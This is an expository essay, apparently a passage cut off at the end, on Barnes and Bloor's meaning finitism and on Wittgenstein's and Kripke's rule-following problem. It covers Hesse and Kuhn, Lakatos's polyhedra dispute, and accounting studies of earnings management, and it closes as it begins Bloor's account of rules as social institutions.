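# Meaning Finitism and Rules as Social Institutions in the Sociology of Scientific Knowledge

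## How finite examples leave the next step open

Meaning finitism is a view about how people apply words and concepts to new cases. Two sociologists at Edinburgh, Barry Barnes and David Bloor, worked it out within the sociology of scientific knowledge (SSK), a field that studies the content of science, and not only its organisation, as something with social causes. A concept has an extension, the set of things it correctly applies to. It is natural to think that meaning settles this set in advance, so that anyone who has learned what "planet" means has already learned enough to classify the next body an astronomer finds. Finitists deny this. On their view a speaker has only finitely many past applications to go on, these do not fix the next correct one, and the people who use the word settle each new case as it comes. (Finitism in mathematics, which concerns infinite objects, is a different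 thing.)

The view draws on a problem the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein raised about following a rule. Bloor takes from Wittgenstein the idea that a rule is a social institution, a pattern of conduct that exists because its participants refer to it, expect it and correct one another by it. Other readers of Wittgenstein dispute this reading, though they work from the same few pages and schoolroom example.

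### The Strong Programme

Bloor came to the problem from a plan for studying science. In *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976) he set out four tenets for the Strong Programme, the Edinburgh version of SSK. Causality means that sociologists must look for the conditions that bring beliefs about, and Bloor expected social causes to work alongside other kinds. Impartiality means that they must explain both true and false beliefs, and both successes and failures. Symmetry means that they must use the same types of cause to explain true and false beliefs, so they may not attribute true beliefs to evidence and false ones to politics. Reflexivity means that the same patterns of explanation must in principle apply to sociology itself.

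A historian of the quarrel over Copernican astronomy who follows the tenets asks why Galileo believed that the Earth moves, just as she asks why Cardinal Bellarmine doubted it. She does not stop at the answer that Galileo was right, but she need not hold that both men were equally right. Barnes and Bloor rejected that idea in 1982, as the philosopher Martin Kusch points out in *Relativism in the Sociology of Scientific Knowledge Revisited*. They claimed only that every belief calls for an inquiry into the local causes of its credibility. *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"* quotes a stricter form of symmetry from Harry Collins, a sociologist of science outside the Edinburgh group, in which the sociologist treats the natural world as though it did not affect our perception of it. Bloor's causality tenet is less strict because it allows for non-social causes.

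Symmetry faces a problem if meanings fix correct use in advance. Someone who used a word correctly would then simply be doing what its meaning required, and the sociologist would seem to have only mistakes left to explain. This does not strictly follow, since even if a meaning fixes which uses are correct, one can still ask what caused people to use the word correctly. But the problem helps explain why Bloor appealed to Wittgenstein on rules in the second edition of his book (1991).

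### The pupil who writes 1004

In section 185 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein describes a pupil who has learned to write out the natural numbers. His teacher then trains him to follow orders of the form "+n", so that at "+1" he writes 0, 1, 2, 3 and at "+2" he writes 0, 2, 4, 6. He does exercises and passes tests on numbers up to 1000. When she asks him to continue the "+2" series beyond 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012.

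The teacher protests that the pupil was supposed to add two, and tells him to look at how he began. He says he thought this was what she wanted, and insists that he went on in the same way. Going over the old examples does not help, because he agrees with her about all of them. Wittgenstein suggests that this pupil naturally understands the order "+2" as the rest of us would understand an order to add two up to 1000, four up to 2000, six up to 3000, and so on. He compares the pupil to someone who responds to pointing by looking along the line from fingertip to wrist.

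The pupil's series matches the teacher's wherever she tested him, and he is neither careless nor dim. Testing him up to 5000 would have revealed the difference, but another pupil's series could still match hers up to 5000 and diverge after that.

A teacher in this position will want to say that she *meant* the pupil to write 1002. In section 186, Wittgenstein asks whether she also meant him to write 1868 after 1866, 100036 after 100034, and so on without end. She surely did not think of each of these steps. She may answer that she meant him always to write the next number but one, and that all the steps follow from this. That answer does not settle the matter, because she and the pupil disagree about what follows from that sentence at a given point. Wittgenstein remarks that it would "almost" be more correct to speak of a new decision at every stage than of a new intuition. The finitists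 rely heavily on that remark, in which "almost" is an important qualification.

Wittgenstein does not deny that the teacher knew what she wanted. On his account in section 187, to say she already knew that the pupil ought to write 1002 is to say something like "she would have answered '1002' if anyone had asked her at the time". That may well be true, but it is a fact about what she would have done, like "if he had fallen into the water, I should have jumped in after him". It does not mean that she had already taken each step of the series in her mind before the pupil reached it.

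Wittgenstein does not deny that a formula can determine its values. In section 189 he describes two ordinary uses of the phrase "determined by a formula". We may mean that people have been trained to use y = x² so that they all get the same y for the same x. Or we may be sorting formulas by kind: y = x² gives one value of y for each x, while y ≠ x² does not. Both statements are true and useful, but they take for granted that people already agree in how they work with formulas, an agreement the pupil does not share.

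### Interpretations, customs and thinking one follows a rule

Explaining the rule further still leaves the next step open. If the teacher adds that "+2" means adding the same amount each time, the pupil can accept this and hold that adding 4 after 1000 *is* the same, given how the series goes. If she then explains "same amount", he can interpret that explanation in his own way too. Wittgenstein writes in section 198 that an interpretation "still hangs in the air along with what it interprets". By an interpretation he means the replacement of one expression of a rule by another. If a rule needs an interpretation before it can guide anybody, then the expression that replaces it needs one too, and the regress has no end.

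In section 201, Wittgenstein states the result as a paradox. No rule could determine a course of action, because every course of action can be made out to accord with the rule. But every course of action can also be made out to conflict with it, so talk of accord and conflict becomes pointless. Wittgenstein calls this a misunderstanding and concludes that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is *not* an interpretation, and that shows itself in what we call following the rule and going against it in actual cases.

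Philosophers dispute how much this concedes to the sceptic. Child (2024), in *Following According to a Rule Is FUNDAMENTAL to Our Language-Game*, reads section 201 as showing that a rule does determine what I have to do at a given point, without needing an interpretation. He is arguing against Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss, who think the same passage gives up the idea that rules determine meaning. Child's reading fits the text well, and it limits what anyone can conclude from the regress alone. The regress defeats one account of how rules guide us but leaves open whether they guide us in some other way.

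Wittgenstein's own positive remarks are about training and custom. In his example, a person goes the way a signpost points because they were trained to react to it that way. He then objects to himself that this gives only the cause of the behavior, and adds that a person goes by a signpost only where signposts are in regular use. In section 199, he says that following a rule ("obeying" in the English translation), making a report, giving an order and playing chess are all customs, or institutions. He opens the section by asking whether one man could follow a rule only once in his life, and answers that there cannot have been only one occasion on which someone followed a rule. He does not explicitly say that one person could not follow a rule alone over many occasions.

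In section 202, Wittgenstein adds a distinction between following a rule and thinking that one is following it. The pupil thinks he is following "+2". If that were enough, 1004 would be right for him and 1002 for the teacher, and neither could ever make a mistake, so there would be no rule to follow. There has to be some standard apart from the person's own impression, and Wittgenstein concludes that nobody can follow a rule "privately". He does not say whether "privately" means in secret, inside one's own head, or simply alone.

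### Plus and quus

The American philosopher Saul Kripke gave the problem its best-known form in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He was cautious about whose argument it was, calling it "Wittgenstein's argument as it struck Kripke" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein*).

Suppose that you have never added a number as large as 57. (You have only ever done finitely many sums, so some such limit exists, and 57 merely keeps the arithmetic small.) Somebody asks you for 68 + 57 and you answer 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" you have always meant another function, quus:

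- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;
- x quus y = 5, otherwise.

Every sum you have done fits quus as well as it fits addition. If you meant quus by "plus" and want to keep using the word the same way, you should answer 5. The argument does not depend on numbers. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, repeats Kripke's example of "tabair", which applies to any table that is not at the base of the Eiffel Tower and any chair that is. If a speaker has never seen furniture there, their past uses of "table" fit both meanings.

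The hypothesis is crazy, and Kripke agrees, but he points out that if it is false, something must make it false. His sceptic asks what *makes it so* that you mean addition, not how anybody *knows* which rule you mean. The question about knowledge looks like an ordinary problem of evidence, like a detective's when two suspects fit the clues. One of them did it, even if the detective never finds out which. To set that problem aside, the sceptic makes sure you lack no evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that she allows you a perfect memory and full access to every fact about your mind and your past behaviour. If you still cannot point to the fact that singles out addition, she concludes, there is no such fact.

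Kripke argues that the obvious candidates for what settles whether you meant plus or quus all fail. A general instruction you once gave yourself is a string of words, open to a deviant reading like any other. A feeling or image that comes with "plus" doesn't settle it either. Your dispositions, meaning what you would answer if asked, cover more sums than you have actually done, but they are also finite. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from addition only for some numbers too large for you to have any disposition to add them. Kripke also objects that a disposition concerns what you *will* say, whereas meaning is supposed to bear on what you *should* say.

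Rule-scepticism is the conclusion that no fact about a person makes it the case that they mean one rule and not another. Kripke found this intolerable as it stands and offered a solution based on the conditions under which a community lets people claim to mean something. Not everyone separates the question of what facts there are about meaning from the question of how you can justify your answer. In Verheggen's volume, Alexander Miller defends the usual view, on which the talk of justification is only a dramatic device for reaching a conclusion about facts. Hannah Ginsborg replies there that the problem does concern knowledge, because if you cannot know that 125 is the right way to go on from your earlier uses of "plus", you do not understand the word. The disagreement affects what would count as a solution, since for Ginsborg a person can know how to go on without first knowing what they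 meant.

### The same gap in a formula

School algebra gives a cleaner picture of part of the problem. Take f(x) = 2x, and set beside it

g(x) = 2x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3),

where c is any number you like. At x = 1, 2 and 3 one of the brackets is zero, so the added term vanishes and both functions give 2, 4 and 6. At x = 4 the brackets come to 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, so f gives 8 and g gives 8 + 6c. With c = 1 that is 14, and with c = −1 it is 2. In fact any number at all can come next: to get v, set c = (v − 8)/6. A fourth example does not help for long, because one can multiply the added term by (x − 4) and open the gap again at 5.

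Most people find it obvious that 8 comes after 2, 4, 6, because doubling is the simpler rule, and this is a sensible way to guess which function somebody has in mind. It does not persuade Kripke's sceptic, because simplicity helps us choose between hypotheses about a fact, and she denies that there is such a fact. James Shaw, another contributor to Verheggen's volume, argues against her that regularity of use can itself help to constitute meaning, so that we meant addition because addition is the most regular continuation of the sums we have done.

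The algebra also shows less than Wittgenstein's case. Three points leave the function open, but once somebody writes down g and a value for c, anyone who knows algebra gets the same result at 4. The pupil had something like the formula, the order "+2", and still continued the series differently. Wittgenstein has an objector mention the algebraic kind of ambiguity in section 213, and answers that doubt was possible in certain circumstances, but that this does not mean anybody *did* doubt. People who continue a series do not normally survey the candidates and pick one.

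A trained model, a system whose responses to new inputs come from parameters adjusted on a finite set of examples, does have to settle on one continuation. If it is given the pairs (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), training measures how far the current function misses them and changes the parameters to reduce the error. Every version of g fits these examples exactly, so something else has to decide between them. If the engineer allows only straight lines, the answer at 4 is 8. If she allows cubic curves and prefers, among those that fit, the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, c is −11/97 and the answer at 4 is about 7.32. Each procedure picks a continuation, but that does not make the continuation correct. To call 7.32 a mistake, we need a standard other than the procedure that produced it. Otherwise whatever the model returned would be right, which is the collapse described in section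 202. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, make a similar point, with finite training data in place of your past uses of "plus". They add that a community's practice of correction fixes which extension counts as correct but does not reveal what capacity produces it.

### Kusch's two divisions

Kusch uses two questions to sort the replies to this problem. One is whether we can make sense of a person following a rule in total isolation. Individualists hold that we can, at least in principle. Communitarians hold that we understand rule-following only by looking at shared practices in which people credit one another with rules and meanings, and that calling somebody a rule-follower gives them a certain social status.

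Meaning determinists and meaning finitists disagree about what it is to follow a rule. For a determinist, it is to have a mental state or disposition that already determines which behaviour is correct. The view can be widened to include anything else already in place, such as a definition or the nature of the thing. For a finitist, a learner starts from exemplars, which are accepted past cases, and judges new cases by their likeness to them. Following the rule means extending the analogy, and in new circumstances this requires deciding which step best fits the precedents. Past use is one of several influences on that decision and does not settle it alone.

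The two questions are independent, so there are four positions. Each gives its own account of what the pupil should write after 1000.

| | Determinist | Finitist |
|---|---|---|
| **Individualist** | Something in the pupil's own mind or dispositions already makes one number right. | The pupil judges for himself which number best continues his examples. |
| **Communitarian** | The community's shared dispositions or conventions already make 1002 right, here and at every later step. | Members of the community take 1002 to be the best continuation of the accepted examples, and hold one another to it. |

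Bloor and Barnes belong in the bottom right-hand cell, where Kusch puts SSK as a whole. Kusch has contributed to SSK and writes as a defender of it. He also draws the relativist conclusion that different groups may extend the same exemplars differently, and that there is no neutral standpoint from which one of them is absolutely right.

The position in that cell needs two arguments. The examples of quus and the deviant pupil count against the determinist column, if they count against anything, and would do so even for someone alone on an island. They do not show that a group must decide the next step. To show that, Bloor needs something like section 202, which holds that a person whose own impression is the only check cannot make a mistake, and a reason why only other people could supply the missing check. A group's history is also finite, so if past uses do not fix the next step for one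 speaker, they do not fix it for a group either. A communitarian finitist therefore has to say that the community's members settle each step as they go, not that its past settled the matter in advance. Barnes and Bloor set out in five theses how they think people do this.

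## Meaning finitism: how Barnes and Bloor explain the use of concepts

Barnes and Bloor published the five theses in *Scientific Knowledge* (1996), written with the historian John Henry. By then they had worked with the idea for about twenty years. They owed it mainly to the philosopher Mary Hesse, who had explained how any one classification is connected to the rest of what people believe, and the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who had described how people first learn a classification.

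### Hesse's network and Kuhn's zoo

When Hesse wrote *The Structure of Scientific Inference* (1974), many philosophers divided the words of science into two languages. Observation words, such as "red", were supposed to be checkable by anybody who looked, while theoretical words, such as "electron", got their use from a theory. Hesse thought there was only one language. In her network model, as Kuznetsov (2020) explains it in *Sociology or Psychology?*, people learn to apply every descriptive word in certain observable situations and also connect it to other words through laws they accept. These laws let them use the word in other situations and give them grounds for withdrawing an earlier application.

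Someone who learned the word "fish" from herring and cod has good reason to call a whale a fish, since it has the right shape and lives in the sea. If she also accepts that fish have gills and do not suckle their young, she has a reason to stop calling it one, although the whale looks the same as before. Hesse accepted that some words are so entrenched that people rarely change how they use them. But she held that entrenchment is a matter of degree, and that no word is safe from revision simply because it describes what we see.

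In his 1978 paper *Polyhedra and the Abominations of Leviticus*, Bloor credits Hesse with the term "finitist" and describes the negotiability of all classifications as central to her model. Kuznetsov argues that she influenced Bloor's early work more than Kuhn did, although commentators usually present the Strong Programme as a radical version of Kuhn. In his papers of the early 1970s, Bloor treated Kuhn and his opponent Karl Popper as holding much the same theory of science, and he looked to Hesse for an alternative. Hesse used her network model to describe the language of science, and Bloor extended it to learning in general.

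Kuhn matters more for Barnes. In his 1974 essay "Second Thoughts on Paradigms", Kuhn imagines a small boy, Johnny, walking through a zoo with his father. The father points to a bird and says it is a swan. Johnny soon points to another "swan", and his father tells him it is a goose. Later he calls a duck a goose, and his father corrects him again. After a few more birds, Johnny can sort swans, geese and ducks as well as his father can. He has learned this from a handful of exemplars, by seeing new birds as like some of them and unlike others, without ever being given a definition. The sorting is easier because the zoo has no birds halfway between a swan and a goose.

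Kuhn thought that scientists learn in the same way. A physics student can recite Newton's second law after one lesson, but she learns to use it by working through problems on pendulums and inclined planes until she sees a new problem as like an old one. Barnes made this the centre of his book *T. S. Kuhn and Social Science* (1982) and treated it as an account of how anybody uses any concept. Kuhn disliked how the Edinburgh school used his work, and Collin (2022), in *Shahryari on Bloor and the Strong Program*, quotes him as calling the programme's claims "absurd".

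### Five theses and an odd bird

Suppose that on the way home Johnny and his father see a bird that neither has met before. It is white and rather long in the neck, like a swan, but it has a goose's bill and is grazing on the bank as geese do. Barnes, Bloor and Henry make five claims about what happens when people put a name to such a thing:

1. The future applications of a term are open-ended.
2. No classification is indefeasibly correct.
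3. Every classification is open to revision.
4. Successive applications of the same term depend on one another.
5. Applications of different terms depend on one another.

How to classify the bird is open-ended because the bird resembles the swans in some respects and the geese in others, and nothing in Johnny's exemplars determines which respects matter more. According to the 1996 book, there is "no specification or template or algorithm fully formed in the present" that could settle which things a term will correctly apply to. Hatherly, Leung and MacKenzie quote this passage in *The finitist accountant*, their chapter in Pinch and Swedberg's *Living in a Material World* (2008). They add that the claim goes beyond the truism that meanings are conventions, which a communitarian determinist can accept.

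Even with a bird book that describes swans as having necks longer than their bodies, Johnny's father would still have to decide where the neck ends and whether to measure it stretched or curved. He would be in the same position as the pupil's teacher after further explanation.

Finitists hold that the use of "swan" is open-ended for the next ordinary swan as well as for unusual birds. The ordinary swan also differs from every swan Johnny has seen, in its exact weight, the pond it is on and many other ways. To call it a swan, he has to treat these differences as irrelevant, which he does so easily that neither he nor his father notices. Most people will grant that "swan" has borderline cases, but finitists make the more contentious claim that meaning leaves typical cases open too, and that only our habits make them look settled.

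Now the father says "goose", and everyone at the pond agrees. Barnes and his co-authors think that no classification, including this one, is indefeasible, or immune to being properly overturned by later argument. The father relied on the bill and the grazing, and somebody who thinks necks matter more can contest the analogy. The father may have good reasons for his view, but he cannot end the argument by appealing to the meaning of "goose", because his opponent is disputing how to extend that meaning to this bird.

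People can later revise judgements they have already made. Years afterwards, a zoologist finds that birds of this kind breed freely with swans but never with geese. The townspeople now say that the bird was a swan all along, and the museum changes the label on its stuffed specimen. A determinist takes "all along" literally and concludes that the townspeople used to be wrong about the bird and are now right. A finitist takes it as part of the new classification, which covers past cases as well as future ones. In principle the townspeople could even reject a bird that Johnny's father had used to teach him "goose", though they would resist doing so. Kusch writes that people usually protect their exemplars and prefer to make changes elsewhere in their web of beliefs.

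Later applications of a term can depend on earlier ones, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the accepted geese have necks of 30 and 40 centimetres, the accepted swans have necks of 70 and 80, and people group each new bird with the accepted bird whose neck length is closest. They call a bird with a 60-centimetre neck a swan, because it is 10 centimetres from the nearest swan and 20 from the nearest goose. But suppose they had first met a bird with a 55-centimetre neck, 15 centimetres from both the nearest goose and the nearest swan, and called it a goose. The 60-centimetre bird would then be only 5 centimetres from a goose, so they would call it a goose too. People do not really sort birds by neck length alone, and finitists do not think they follow any such formula.

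Naming the bird also affects how people use other words. If they call it a goose, it is not a swan, and "swan" now covers less than it might have. If the local law allows people to shoot geese but not swans, the classification also helps to decide who is a poacher. Hatherly and his co-authors make the same point about "murder". Whether a killing was murder depends on how people apply "dead", "person" and "responsible". Doctors had to reconsider "dead" for patients who still breathe but whose brains have stopped working. People dispute "person" in arguments over abortion, and "responsible" when a defendant pleads insanity. Barnes, Bloor and Henry are restating Hesse's network here, in which a change in the use of one word can spread to others through the laws that connect them.

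### What moves people to one answer

If the exemplars allow both "swan" and "goose", why do people usually settle on one quickly and without a quarrel? In *Wittgenstein, Rules and Institutions* (1997), Bloor answers with a list of causes, which Hatherly and colleagues quote: instinct, human biology, sense experience, people's interactions with one another, their immediate purposes, their training and the sanctions they expect.

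Several of these would affect how people classify the bird by the pond. People notice some likenesses without being taught, probably including those of size, colour and movement. Training then makes some likenesses more noticeable and others less so. If Johnny's father mostly corrected him about necks, necks will stand out to him now. What people are doing also matters. A warden counting grazing birds will group this one with the geese, because for her purposes it behaves like one.

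Interests are more lasting stakes in the outcome. A shooting club gains if the bird is a goose, and a society that raises money to protect swans gains if it is a swan. Both groups can be sincere. Club members will attend to the bill and the grazing because those features suit them, and they may find the resemblance to a goose overwhelming. If the two groups disagree, they may turn to the museum's curator. Once she has labelled the specimen "goose", most people will defer to her, and schoolchildren will learn the word from her label. So authority also affects later cases, because it supplies the exemplars.

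People also want to coordinate. Two wardens who add up their counts every evening will get meaningless totals if one lists a bird as a swan and the other lists it as a goose. They may not care which word they use, but each has a reason to use the same word as the other. This helps to explain why usage settles even when nobody has a stake in which word is used, and why somebody who privately thinks "swan" keeps saying "goose".

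Any evidence the curator has about how the bird breeds is a reason for her decision, and for Bloor it can also be a cause. Kuznetsov explains that Bloor used Hesse's network to describe everyday and scientific thinking in the same terms, and saw in it no opposition between what is rational and what has causes. A sociologist can accept that the evidence influenced the curator and still ask why she gave more weight to breeding than to bills.

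The list of causes does not follow from the five theses. Collin argues that Bloor conflates normative social determination, in which only a community's consensus fixes what counts as a correct use of a word, with causal social determination, in which social factors bring about people's particular uses of it. Collin points out that neither implies the other. A community could supply the only standard for "goose" even if its members all used the word alike and no class interest or mood of the age affected any of them. He adds that Bloor first used "social causes" to mean things like class interests, but that once he relied on Wittgenstein, the phrase came to cover anything other than the compulsion of a rule.

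Collin is right about the logic. If the five theses are true, "the meaning required it" is no longer enough to explain why people said "goose", so other explanations are possible. Interests are only one of these. Historians and sociologists have to show from the evidence whether interests made the difference in a particular case.

### Is the choice free, conscious or cut off from the world?

Barnes, Bloor and Henry write that we "decide" how to extend an analogy. None of them thinks that a person looking at the bird considers the options and picks whichever she likes, but the word "decide" suggests this and has caused confusion.

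In the 1997 passage, Bloor does say that logic and meanings would let us take our concepts in any direction, but he says this to introduce a list of the things that do constrain us. A woman who called the odd bird a teapot would go against her own perception and training, and against everybody around her. Hatherly and colleagues remark that one cannot in practice get away with murder by pointing out that "murder" is open to interpretation.

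Finitists accept that people usually don't notice a choice when they apply a concept. Hatherly and colleagues contrast a beginner, who looks at an item and wonders which of several labels to give it, with an experienced birdwatcher, who glances at a bird and thinks "that is an oystercatcher" without thinking that she is classifying anything. Wittgenstein wrote in section 219 of the *Investigations* that when he follows a rule he does not choose, but follows it "blindly". Finitists can agree with him. When they call the birdwatcher's judgement a choice, they mean that her exemplars were compatible with another answer, whether or not it occurred to her. This is a strained use of the word "choice", and they might have done better to avoid it.

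Finitists accept that the world affects what people believe. The most damaging misreading of their view was that it treats knowledge as purely a social construction. Bloor's causality tenet already allowed for causes that are not social. Kuznetsov describes the early Strong Programme as a building with two floors. On the lower floor, perception keeps beliefs in touch with things. On the upper floor, where society has its main influence, thinking makes beliefs cohere. The bird's bill and neck affect what people at the pond see and therefore what they say. Finitists deny only that the bill and neck determine which word is correct.

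Bloor did not always write carefully about this. In the 1978 paper he says that mathematics is whatever comes out of social negotiation, "and nothing more". But near the end he says that no theory could show knowledge to be purely social, because our psychological and physical make-up always plays a part, and in an appendix he traces our idea of a polyhedron to our experience of material things. These later remarks fit the rest of his work, and the first claim is an overstatement.

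### Which solids are polyhedra

The paper is also the best-known attempt to show that finitism applies even to geometry, where one would most expect to find concepts with fixed extensions. Bloor took his material from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who had reconstructed a long dispute about solids with flat faces as an argument between a teacher and his pupils. Lakatos (1963) published the first part as an article, *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, and the whole appeared as a book in 1976.

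In 1758 Leonhard Euler proposed that in any polyhedron the number of corners (V), minus edges (E), plus faces (F), is 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Augustin-Louis Cauchy later devised a proof. He imagined the solid as hollow and made of rubber, removed one face, and stretched the rest out flat. If Euler was right, V − E + F should now be 1. Cauchy then drew diagonals until every face was a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same. He then removed the triangles from the outside, one at a time. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one face and one corner, so the total again stays the same. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, as required.

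Then people produced solids that do not obey the formula.

| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Two tetrahedra joined at one corner | 7 | 12 | 8 | 3 |
| Cylinder | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Simon Lhuilier noticed the hollow cube in 1812, and Johann Hessel rediscovered it in 1832. Both had been looking at crystals, which sometimes take this form. Mathematicians had to decide whether it refuted Euler's theorem or was not a polyhedron at all. Some excluded the awkward solids, which Lakatos called monster-barring. Ernest de Jonquières, for example, said that a solid shaped like a picture frame was not a polyhedron in the ordinary sense. Others kept the solids and restricted the theorem, which Lakatos called exception-barring. Ludwig Matthiessen instead adjusted the monsters by finding hidden edges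 and faces in them that made the sum come to 2. The long definitions of "polyhedron" that now open a textbook chapter came out of this dispute.

Bloor concludes that Cauchy's proof had no predetermined consequences for solids that nobody had yet considered. In his view, people confer the status of counterexample, as a monarch confers a knighthood, rather than discover that a solid had it all along. The history supports him to the extent that neither past use nor the proof settled the matter for the mathematicians concerned, who were as competent as anybody alive. It also illustrates how applications of concepts depend on one another, because anyone who decided how to classify the hollow cube was also deciding what counted as a "face" or an "edge" and how widely a theorem applied.

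A determinist can describe the same events differently. She may say that before 1812 "polyhedron" was vague, or that different people used it for different classes of solid. On her account, Cauchy meant roughly the convex solids, and his theorem is true of those. Later mathematicians replaced a vague concept with several sharp ones, each with a fixed extension. Bloor anticipates the objection that Lakatos has only shown that sentences change their truth when words change their meaning. He replies that stretching concepts is an ordinary part of mathematical reasoning, and that mathematicians adjust definitions and theorems together to keep the whole system in order. That is a good description of what they did, but it does not show that they extended one concept rather than replacing it with another, and the historical record may not be able to show this.

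Bloor wants the stronger conclusion that people could reopen any concept, including "edge" and "corner". Lakatos's editors, John Worrall and Elie Zahar, resisted something close to this in notes they added to the book. They said that a valid proof admits no counterexample, however one interprets its descriptive terms. For example, "all A are B" and "C is an A" entail that C is a B, whatever A, B and C may be. Bloor answers that people could stretch "all" as well, and that mathematicians can always argue about whether a formal version captures the original proof. The second answer is stronger, because mathematicians can actually have a dispute about translation. Somebody could use "all" in a new way, but a determinist will say that this person has changed the subject. Everyone in the story also agreed that a cube is a polyhedron and has eight corners. Collin cites Wittgenstein's remark, in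 section 240, that mathematicians do not come to blows over whether somebody has followed a rule. A finitist can reply that agreement needs explaining as much as dispute does, but then the argument for finitism about ordinary cubes has to come from the general considerations about rules, not from the quarrel over hollow cubes.

Bloor also tried to explain who responded in which way. He borrowed two measures from the anthropologist Mary Douglas. "Group" is how sharply a community separates its members from outsiders, and "grid" is how elaborately it divides and ranks people within. He predicted monster-barring in closed groups with little internal structure, where people treat an anomaly like an intruder. He expected large institutions with many ranks to make adjustments and exceptions, and open competition to favour people who use a counterexample to build a better proof. Lakatos dated the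 deliberate use of this method to Philipp Seidel's work of 1847, and Bloor connected it with changes in the Prussian universities. These had been closed corporations that chose their own professors, but after Napoleon defeated Prussia in 1806, government ministries took over appointments and judged candidates by their publications. By the 1840s professors were competing to make discoveries.

The dates fit, but the evidence is thin, and Bloor acknowledges some of its weaknesses. Seidel worked in Munich, outside Prussia. Jonquières barred solids with cavities and tunnels as monsters but adjusted star-shaped ones to fit, so he gave two of the responses from the same social position. Bloor also placed individual mathematicians on Douglas's scales by how they argued in Lakatos's text, so their placement cannot test whether social position explains their arguments. That test would have needed independent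 evidence about their careers and institutions. The scheme remains a hypothesis, as Bloor presented it.

### Expense or asset

Accounting offers better evidence about interests, because money gives some people a clear stake in a classification. Hatherly, Leung and MacKenzie, who write as finitists, begin by asking how a company should classify its spending. An expense reduces this year's profit by its full amount, while the cost of an asset reduces profit gradually, through a yearly charge called depreciation. Suppose a company made £6 million this year before counting the £10 million it spent renovating its offices. If the renovation is an expense, the company made a loss of £4 million. If it is an asset that will last five years and loses value evenly, the yearly charge is £2 million and the company made a profit of £4 million, even though it spent the same amount of cash.

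Buying a building is clearly the purchase of an asset, but it is less clear whether renovating or painting it is. Salaries seem to be expenses, but if the employees are researchers, their work may earn money for years. An airline has to decide whether a new aircraft will be useful for 20, 30 or 40 years. American accountants tried to deal with such questions by writing more rules. They had six brief rules in 1934 and 159 standards by 2007, some over 100 pages long. If rules determined how they should be applied, we would expect accountants to have less discretion as the rules multiplied.

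To find out whether it had, Hatherly and colleagues turned to research on earnings management, which is the use of permitted discretion to make profits look better or worse. It excludes fraud, such as inventing invoices. Jennifer Jones studied American firms in five industries, including copper, footwear and cars, that were asking the government for protection from imports. They were more likely to get it if they seemed to be struggling. She looked at accruals, which are entries such as depreciation that change reported profit without any immediate movement of cash, and estimated how large they would normally have been. In the years when the government investigated, the firms' accruals were lower than her estimates by a statistically significant amount. Companies about to sell shares to the public for the first time have the opposite incentive, and 62 percent of them had higher accruals than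 a similar company chosen for comparison, against the 50 percent expected by chance.

David Burgstahler and Ilia Dichev examined the profits that American companies reported between 1976 and 1994. They found suspiciously few small losses and many small profits. They estimated that 30 to 44 percent of the firms that would otherwise have shown a slight loss used their discretion to report a profit.

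In these studies, judgements follow the incentives, and Bloor has no such evidence about his mathematicians. Part of this pattern still has other explanations. A manager who sees a small loss coming can avoid it by cutting maintenance or pushing sales, and then the profit is real. Jones's method also depends on an estimate of normal accruals, and different estimates give different results. Hatherly and colleagues mention both problems and concede that hardly anybody had watched accountants at work, although Leung had by then spent seven months observing them.

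The studies concern people who knew they had room for judgement and used it. They therefore provide little evidence about the routine entries that bookkeepers make without deliberating, to which finitism is also supposed to apply. Hatherly and colleagues suspect that this routine work constrains the managers above. Accounting software limits who can change an entry and records every change, so a manager who wants a better profit figure will usually leave the bookkeepers' entries alone and reclassify items at a higher level. They point out that Bloor's list of constraints does not include such technology.

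Comparisons between countries bear more directly on whether rules fix their applications. In 1993 the carmaker Daimler-Benz reported a profit of 615 million marks under German rules and a loss of 1,839 million under American ones, but this gives the finitist little support, because a determinist can say that the two sets of rules define different quantities. Britain and France provide stronger evidence, since they had similar rules for depreciation and their accountants typically applied them quite differently. After the European Union adopted common standards in 2005, the accounting firm KPMG found that a company's home country and its previous national rules still had the greatest influence on the choices it made. So people with the same written rule applied it differently, according to what they had learned to do before, as a finitist would expect. A determinist can still answer that the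 standards deliberately leave some matters open, and that where they do not, as with the electricity bill, accountants in Paris and London do the same thing.

An internal auditor at WorldCom, the American telephone company that collapsed in 2002, refused to go along with the way it classified some of its costs. The company had leased more network capacity from other firms than it used, and had recorded the cost of the unused part as the purchase of an asset. Hatherly and colleagues find no sign that the auditor had anything to gain, and think she felt strongly that these costs were expenses. Her training may well explain why she felt this, and Bloor's list of causes can include it. But she thought she was identifying a wrong classification, rather than reporting the effects of her training. To say whether she was right, we need a standard as well as a list of causes.

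## Rules as institutions: how a community makes a standard

The WorldCom auditor was certain that the leased capacity was an expense, but her certainty did not make it one. On Bloor's view, a classification is right or wrong because of the practice of the people who make such classifications and correct one another's. Wittgenstein had called following a rule an institution without explaining the word, and Bloor wrote *Wittgenstein, Rules and Institutions* to explain it. According to finitism, nothing already in place fixes the next step, so Bloor has to explain how there can still be a step that a person *ought* to take.

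Bloor uses the word "institution" more broadly than the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions*, which reserves it for larger arrangements and treats rules, conventions and rituals as their simpler components. He counts a single rule as an institution because he thinks rules, marriages and currencies all exist in the same peculiar way, which is easiest to see with money.

### Why a metal disc is a coin

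Bloor (2016), in *The Pendulum as a Social Institution*, starts with a customer handing a baker a metal disc in exchange for a loaf. The disc is a coin, but a complete chemical analysis would not reveal this. Bloor says that for a disc to be a coin, people must also regard it, treat it and refer to it as a coin, and believe it to be one. He uses "call" as shorthand for all of these, including responses without words, such as dropping the disc in the till.

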